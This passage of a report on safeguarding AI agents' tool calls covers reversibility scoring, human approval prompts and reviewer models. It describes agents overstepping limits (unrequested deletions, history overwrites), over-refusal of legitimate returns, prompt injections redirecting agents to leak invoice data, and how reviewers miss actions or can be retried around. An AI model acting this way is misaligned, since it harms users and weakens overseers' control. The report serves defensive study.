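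Taking the minimum prevents several easy steps from offsetting a bad one, as they could in an average. But it ignores the number of steps, so ten calls that each score 0.81 would pass together, although each leaves the customer slightly worse off. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose among undo sequences that have already passed. The minimum rule therefore suits destructive calls better than costly ones.

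The 0.80 threshold matters because the scores take only a few values. Among 979 sequences that POLAR approved, every score was 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 or 0.81. The sequences that scored 0.855 or 0.81 consist of compensable actions and make up about a third of the total. With a threshold of 0.90, POLAR would have refused all of them.

### POLAR's test results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They used six models in the airline, retail and telecoms domains. For each combination of model and domain (a cell), they attempted 150 runs both with and without POLAR. The table gives the mean task reward without POLAR and then with it. Reward is roughly the share of runs in which the agent completed the task correctly.

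| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

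Reward rose in eight of the 18 cells. Several changes were small, and errors removed many runs, including 81 of the 150 that Gemini attempted in retail without POLAR. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared matching runs of the same task. In that comparison, four cells showed a gain clearly distinguishable from zero and four showed a clear loss.

The losses are mainly in retail and among the two models that did best without POLAR. In retail, gpt-oss-120b's completion rate fell from about 46% of tasks to 21%. POLAR refused returns and exchanges of delivered goods most often, because the notes list them as having an external side effect. Customers often ask for these, and an assistant that refuses them can't do its job. In the airline domain, the stronger agents also did worse with POLAR, probably because they made fewer mistakes for it to stop, though Kang and colleagues treat this as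 only one possible explanation. None of the six models is a frontier model, so the results give little reason to expect that adding POLAR to a frontier model would help.

The gains don't show that POLAR prevented harm either. Reward measures whether a task ended correctly, and nobody labelled the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless. If the correct outcome is to leave a booking alone, a program that refuses every change will earn the reward without assessing any of the calls. POLAR might also stop a harmful call and still receive zero reward, because the customer's real request would be unfinished.

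Kang and colleagues tested a version of POLAR restricted to exact inverses on the airline tasks with Qwen3 8B. The airline notes contain no exact inverses, so this version refused nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. In this setting, the search for an undo sequence may add nothing beyond the effect of refusing most changes.

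### Mistakes in the ratings

POLAR can wrongly approve a call if its notes leave out one of the call's effects, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the note-writer records that reactivating an account undoes a suspension but forgets that a suspension also emails everyone at the customer's company. The search finds an exact inverse and approves the call. POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the call or try out the undo, so it wouldn't catch the omission.

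People who rate the same tools can also reach very different answers. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their registry with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as fully restorable, Sufi left one in that class and moved the other 30 to riskier ones. Because Sufi was a co-author and had AI assistance, the review doesn't establish which ratings are right. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

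The schemes differ widely in how they rate an email to a customer. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Younesi puts an email to an outsider in R2, the second-highest tier. Waghmare and Sufi put it in their highest class, irreversible, and POLAR scores it zero. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong opening hours, but it can't undo the disclosure of another company's invoices. The strict schemes are safer here, but a support assistant that needed approval for every reply would be of little use. A good rating has to consider the email's content and recipient, neither of which can be determined from the tool's name in any of these schemes.

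Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether a more elaborate rating would catch more attacks, using 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, a prompt injection had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. Simply pausing every write for approval would have caught 18 of those actions. Their own system also pauses any call that could send data out once the session has read some, and it would have caught all 29. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a request for a web page as a possible way to leak data.

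Over 1,209 harmless runs, the more elaborate system would have prompted users 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. This weakens one of the main arguments for rating calls, that it interrupts users less, though a system with different rules might do better.

Even a perfect reversibility rating doesn't establish whether the user is entitled to the action. If the assistant suspends the wrong M. Keller's account, the firm can reactivate it in seconds, but the assistant still should not have suspended it. A customer is entitled to have her own account erased, even though the erasure can't be undone. `get_invoices(1041)` changes no data, so there is nothing to restore even when it shows the invoices to the wrong company. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as a supplement to authorisation.

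One variant of POLAR looks for the user's permission when it finds no acceptable way to undo a call. It searches the user's last three messages for a word such as "yes", "ok" or "please", and lets the call run if it finds one. Otherwise it asks the user to confirm. A customer who writes "please check my invoice" would pass this search without having agreed to anything irreversible. Kang and colleagues haven't validated the word search, and they withheld the variant's results because their archived records conflicted.

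## Asking a person to approve risky calls

Before an assistant deletes an account, the client can show the customer the call and wait for her answer. Her answer is much better evidence of what she wants than a "please" in an earlier message, because she knows what she meant. If her company has two employees called M. Keller, she probably knows which one has left, but the assistant may not. Likewise, only the user who asked an agent to clean up old branches knew whether that included the copies on the server.

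Approval also makes a person responsible for the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how major agent platforms pause before consequential actions until a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. If a deletion turns out to be wrong, the firm can find out who approved it and what the prompt showed them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release can't replace this kind of check. Developers build agents to handle many tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and someone has to judge the actions as they happen. Mitchell and her colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and override a system's output.

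For a deletion that nobody can undo, the prompt is also the last chance to save the account.

### Which calls should wait for a person?

Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, a guide for people who deploy agents, lists seven kinds of action that need human approval. They overlap with the three classes as follows.

| Action on Stanford's list | Class of harm it can cover |
|---|---|
| Deletions | Destructive |
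| Updates to systems of record | Destructive, if the update overwrites the only copy of something |
| Deployments | Destructive, if the new version damages live data |
| Spending | Costly |
| External communications and publishing | Tenant-scoped, if the message contains a customer's data |
| Permission changes | Tenant-scoped, if the change opens data to more people |

Reading another customer's data isn't on the list, so `get_invoices(1041)` would run without a prompt, no matter who asked. Stanford addresses that risk with narrow credentials and record-level permissions, which are system limits. "Spending" doesn't obviously cover computing time or a shared quota, and Stanford recommends rate limits separately.

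Applied literally, the list would make the support assistant ask for approval before every forty-cent search and every reply to a customer. Reviewing each reply could stop the assistant from sending a customer another company's invoices, but only if the reviewer noticed whose they were.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a general test instead of a list. A model checks each proposed action and requires approval if it is irreversible or potentially harmful or impactful, such as making a purchase or sending an email. This covers actions that nobody thought to list, but "impactful" is so vague that the agent could ask about nearly everything.

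### How often would the client have to ask?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how many calls can't be undone. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. Claude read each call in context and scored its risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). It scored the agent's independence on a similar scale. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for independence.

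Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. A person could also be involved in some way without having approved the call.

The low share of irreversible calls, 0.8%, favours selective prompting, in which the client asks only about the calls that matter most. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls in a day would need approval for about four of them, few enough for a person to read each prompt carefully. The number of prompts also depends on how well the client recognises irreversible calls. If it catches all of them but also flags 5% of the rest, it would prompt for 8 irreversible calls and about 50 others in every 1,000. About six in seven of those prompts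 would be unnecessary, though 58 prompts is still far fewer than 1,000.

The share of irreversible calls also varies by job. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can reverse most edits to code. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a support assistant that emails customers all day would have a much higher share. Costly and tenant-scoped calls would still need other controls.

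The estimate is rough for other reasons too. Anthropic saw only traffic to its own models, one call at a time, and couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. It believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Claude did all the scoring, and the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy constraints. The calls also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have taken on longer tasks since then.

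### Approving less and interrupting more

The study also looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

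Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. It therefore advises policymakers not to require approval for every action, because it expects that to create friction without necessarily improving safety. It acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each step.

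Users' reasons for interrupting Claude suggest that safety is seldom their main concern. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing a dangerous action. Interrupting can work well for costly calls, since a user who notices a runaway series of searches can stop it and save most of the budget. But a deletion may finish before anyone can react, so replacing approval with watching removes the most protection when calls are destructive.

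### How Claude Code users respond to prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which the agent can present before it starts work.

Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter rule is almost as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

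A careful reviewer will approve nearly all proposed commands if nearly all of them are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The figure for plans isn't directly comparable, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Researchers would need to include dangerous commands to test whether people notice them.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

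In a controlled trial, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to approve or refuse an agent's commands in a test environment. The testers knew it as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the trial measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

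Anthropic gave the same commands to the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode. The company reports how many commands each side stopped and how many they disagreed on. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone.

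The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised where in the session the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have seen more prompts beforehand, and some of the fall could reflect differences between testers.

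The testers would probably have done better on their own projects. Here they had no code of their own to lose, and someone else had set the task, which removed much of the advantage of knowing what the user meant. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a plausible mistake would have been harder to spot.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the trial in a post promoting auto mode. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the model refused in the trial, and a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

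Anthropic found a similar pattern in real work when it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

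### Evidence from other researchers

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

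They caught different kinds of harm at about the same rate. In this group, 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, 32% approved buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and 35% let the assistant read private messages. The messages were the user's own, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice another customer's data.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave people a reason to keep looking. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can review a short series of readable prompts fairly well, but not a long series of technical ones.

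Programmers report paying uneven attention to permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may actually review requests less carefully.

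About 77% of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 69% were less likely to grant a deletion, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. This pattern works for destructive calls, but it means tenant-scoped reads get the least scrutiny. Most respondents would never grant access to sensitive data, so they might object if a prompt made clear what a call would return. But a customer can't authorise access to another company's invoices, however carefully they check the request.

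In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, calls were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both problems. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The collection includes only failures and security weaknesses, so it can't show how often approval works.

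Products often make the problem worse by offering only extremes. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could neither inspect nor control.

### Asking less often and asking about plans

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results come from bad prompts and that better ones might work. The simplest improvement is to ask less often. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a method for choosing a few points during a task to ask for confirmation. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred it to confirming only at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

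That experiment measured speed and preference, but fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved some actions itself and sent participants 10 of the 18, including all 7 excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, a slightly smaller share than people who reviewed everything. However, a drop from 18 prompts to 10 is small compared with one from 500 to 4, and nobody in the experiment saw enough prompts to become as tired as a programmer might.

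Yan also had a third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than the group that reviewed every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran, 133 ran because a participant approved them when asked. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish that.

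Asking users to approve plans makes better use of their knowledge of what they want, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they do read the plans. But a plan to "delete the duplicate account" may not specify which account the agent will delete. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, although the agent can depart from it. An irreversible call therefore needs its own prompt showing the final arguments, even if the user has approved the plan.

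### Showing the consequences

An approval prompt can also describe what a call will do, since the text of the call may not make this clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the prompt shows where the contents came from.

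Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
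| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence didn't help when the harm depended on several steps in sequence. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence statement. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, but real users would see a far smaller share, so they might become less watchful.

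The statement has to come from a source that an attacker can't influence. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own account. This matters because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

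Warnings help more if people can easily check them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% detected a problem after seeing a notice at the start, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work. The alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, which was easy to check, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email, which took more effort. Technical experts did no better than other participants. Some people who missed the attack said that the alerts had increased their trust in the system.

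For changes to files, the client can wait to ask for approval until the user can see the actual result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them as a batch. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret, so YoloFS asks for permission before sensitive reads.

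Informative prompts take time, so they are practical only when rare. At 33 seconds each, four prompts a day would take about two minutes, but 500 would take more than four and a half hours. Even with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved about one unsafe request in four. A firm that must not lose an account therefore needs a backup as well as an approval step.

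## Review by a second model

A reviewer model checks every call equally carefully, however many came before. In Anthropic's trial, it stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But each check takes time and computing power. Instructing the acting model to be careful would take less of both, since it already has the task and its planned action in context.

### Can the acting model judge its own calls?

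Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models often recognise a risk and take it anyway. They used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model plays the part of the tools, so that no real files or accounts are at stake. From runs in which an agent had done something risky, they selected 328 and built three tests from each:

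1. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short description, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they matter. It then answers whether the action is risky.
2. In the identification test, the model answers the same question after reading the full record of the run, with the actual tool calls.
3. In the execution test, the model takes over the run just before the risky action and decides what to do next. It passes only if a grading model finds almost no risk in its actions.

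The last two columns of the table show how two remedies changed the execution score.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with a separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
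| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The study's design partly explains the gap between the first three columns. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the first two tests. The execution scores are low partly because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

The gain from a separate reviewer is more informative because the reviewer and the agent were the same model. A second call, made only to criticise the proposed action, raised the execution score by an average of 55.3 percentage points over the unaided agent. It also outperformed safety instructions for all eight models tested. Helpfulness barely changed in most cases, so the reviewer wasn't just blocking every action.

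Part of the gain came from having the model first summarise the run in general terms. In one example, an agent was about to share financial data. The reviewer flagged the date range when it had no summary, but with one it flagged that the user hadn't agreed to send sensitive information at all.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason why a model would do better as a reviewer than as an agent. Developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas a reviewer has no task to finish.

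This pressure affects agents even when they are free to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, ran 12 models through 144 ToolEmu scenarios with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two. An agent that was merely allowed to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. Under the third set of instructions, the agent stopped and asked.

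On a safety scale from 0 to 3, permission to quit raised the average score by 0.17 and the strict instructions raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect depended heavily on the model: Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 because it quit 72% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Adding such instructions takes little effort and is worthwhile for models that follow them, but a developer can't assume that a given model will follow them.

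These models are all at least a year old, and the gap may have narrowed. GPT-5, among the newest in the second study, scored 1.78 for safety without any mention of quitting, far above the other 11. A July 2026 evaluation commissioned by Anthropic compared newer agents with and without a reviewer, but it measured resistance to prompt injection, not an agent's judgement of its own plans. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without a reviewer and 5.83% with one. A reviewer added little for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which already resisted nearly all attacks. Their average was 0.09% without a reviewer and zero with one.

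### Which calls reach the reviewer in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code sends only some calls to its reviewer model. Anthropic's current documentation gives a fixed order, which in outline is as follows:

1. The client applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip review.
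2. It runs read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder without review. Edits to certain protected files are an exception.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the client returns the reason to the acting model.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because programmers can inspect them through version control. This is reasonable for files with a saved version, but version control can't restore text that nobody saved to it.

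Narrow allow rules still apply in step 1, so a rule for running a project's tests lets those commands run without review. Anthropic warns that such a rule can also let through a destructive argument its author didn't foresee. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents this by suspending every allow rule for shell commands, but it delays each command.

Recognised commands to delete the whole file system or the user's home directory are too dangerous to leave to the second model. By default, ordinary code in the client handles them instead, and no allow rule can approve them.

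### The block rules and the three classes

The reviewer works from written rules in plain English. Anthropic's March 2026 post on auto mode sorts the default block rules into four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data:** for example, mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data outside.
- **Weakening security:** for example, turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Crossing trust boundaries:** for example, running code from an unfamiliar source or searching stored credentials for one that works.
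- **Skipping review or affecting other people:** for example, deploying to production or changing jobs that the agent didn't create.

Anthropic divides the rules further by whether the user can override them. A hard block always applies, but a written exception or a clear request from the user for that exact action overrides a soft block. The built-in hard block covers sending data out, while deletions fall under soft blocks because users often have good reasons to delete things.

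The published default rules cover the three classes unevenly.

| Class | Default rules that apply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session; discarding unsaved code changes; tearing down infrastructure; deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name | Destructive edits inside the project, which skip review |
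| Tenant-scoped | Sending sensitive data outside; copying data from a location listed as sensitive; putting account details in a message without the user's authorisation | Whether the person asking has a right to a particular customer's record |
| Costly | None aimed at spending or quotas | Price, running total and remaining quota |

The rules for the destructive class are the most detailed. One rule blocks a recursive deletion if its target is a variable whose value the reviewer can't determine. The agent can then try again with the actual path written out, so the reviewer can judge a specific target.

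For tenant-scoped access, the operator has to give the reviewer the missing information in prose. Anthropic suggests describing where sensitive data is stored, who may see it, and any infrastructure that several customers share. A support firm could write that invoices must go only to the company they belong to, but the reviewer would still need information identifying that company.

A developer can write a rule about money. *Defaults and rule-list behavior*, the documentation for an unofficial imitation of auto mode, lists purchases, bookings and subscriptions among its soft blocks. Such a rule would catch a single unexpected purchase. But the assistant runs forty-cent market searches as part of its normal work, and the rule would stop either all of them or none.

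### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example by falsely claiming that the user had approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually appear there. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer sees the attempt, which the user didn't ask for, but not the page.

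Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer different information. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The reviewer judges what a command will do as well as how it is written. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. This is an advantage over rules that match text, such as the rule against `git push` that misses `git -C . push`.

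Hiding tool results from the reviewer is a problem when the right decision depends on them. Suppose a customer asks the support assistant to delete M. Keller's account. The assistant looks up the name, finds two accounts and calls `delete_account(88)`. The reviewer receives the request and the call, but not the search results that list both accounts. If it blocks the call because the customer never named account 88, as it would in Anthropic's "cancel my job" example, it would also block the deletion of the right account. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer can't distinguish an identifier the agent found from one it invented.

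Later versions restore some of this context without exposing the reviewer to arbitrary text. The client checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard code changes, and sends the reviewer what it finds. According to Anthropic, developers can also attach notes to a call's result for the reviewer to read. The support firm could use such a note to state which company owns account 88.

A separate check scans tool results for signs of prompt injection before the acting model reads them. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the result.

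### How the reviewer decides whether the user agreed

Most dangerous actions are acceptable if the user wants them, so the reviewer has to judge what the user has agreed to. By default, it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and the reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

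To lift a soft block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the code's history) isn't enough unless the user also identifies the branch. Each approval normally covers only one action.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent can't decide for itself that the restriction has ended. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the client shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

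### Two stages, and what happens after a refusal

The reviewer works in two stages to save time. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block the call if in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same material again, reasons through it and makes the final decision.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After the reviewer blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, the client goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic stopped an unattended run at this point because there was nobody to ask. The current client refuses the call but lets the run continue, which gives a persistent agent more chances to find a call that passes.

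The limit matters because each retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If a dangerous call had an independent 17% chance of passing on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would pass about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same reviewer will often object for the same reason, but the risk over a session is still higher than the risk for one call.

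Refusals can also block the legitimate part of a user's task. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reviewer that can ask for a revised plan as well as allow or refuse. They tested it with several agents, including GPT-5.1. When attackers had planted instructions in tool results, this reviewer cut their success rate against GPT-5.1 from 27.4% to 11.4%. The agent completed 72.8% of its tasks, compared with 70.4% without a reviewer. A stricter reviewer in the same system cut the attackers' success rate to 3.5%, but the agent completed only 52.3% of its tasks. Asking for revisions therefore preserved more useful work but let more attacks through.

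### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of calls in March 2026. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
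|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of them by mistake, and the full system about 40. With the full system, an agent that makes 500 calls in a day would run into about two false blocks instead of 42. That is few enough for the agent to retry each blocked call without bothering the user.

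The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged. It can't catch calls the first stage missed, so adding it could only raise the number of misses or leave it unchanged. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

The size of that increase is uncertain because there were only 52 cases. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine missed cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs. It is also probably too low, because Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune that stage.

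The 17% miss rate may also be too low, because Anthropic's cases include only overeager actions that a person noticed, at the time or later. If the actions that people overlook are also harder for a model to spot, the true rate is higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asking the user can settle such a case in seconds.

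Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer in response to adversarial testing by an outside company. This reduced the reviewer's miss rate on that company's artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

### Flagged sessions and use in production

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was rarer in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or above counted as serious, which includes deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had a lower rate of unrequested harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

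However, these percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. The percentages would then imply about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so manual mode would be safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined or what share of each mode's sessions its system flagged, so the comparison can't establish which mode causes less harm.

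Reports from customers are also hard to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes an analysis at the payroll company Gusto in which about 10% of sessions contained a refusal. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Most of the refusals at Gusto could therefore be mistakes, though one engineer there said the refusals he saw made sense.

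The same companies add their own controls. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use settings to forbid recursive deletions. A Gusto engineer leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Gusto also restricts its agents' permissions before auto mode reviews a call.

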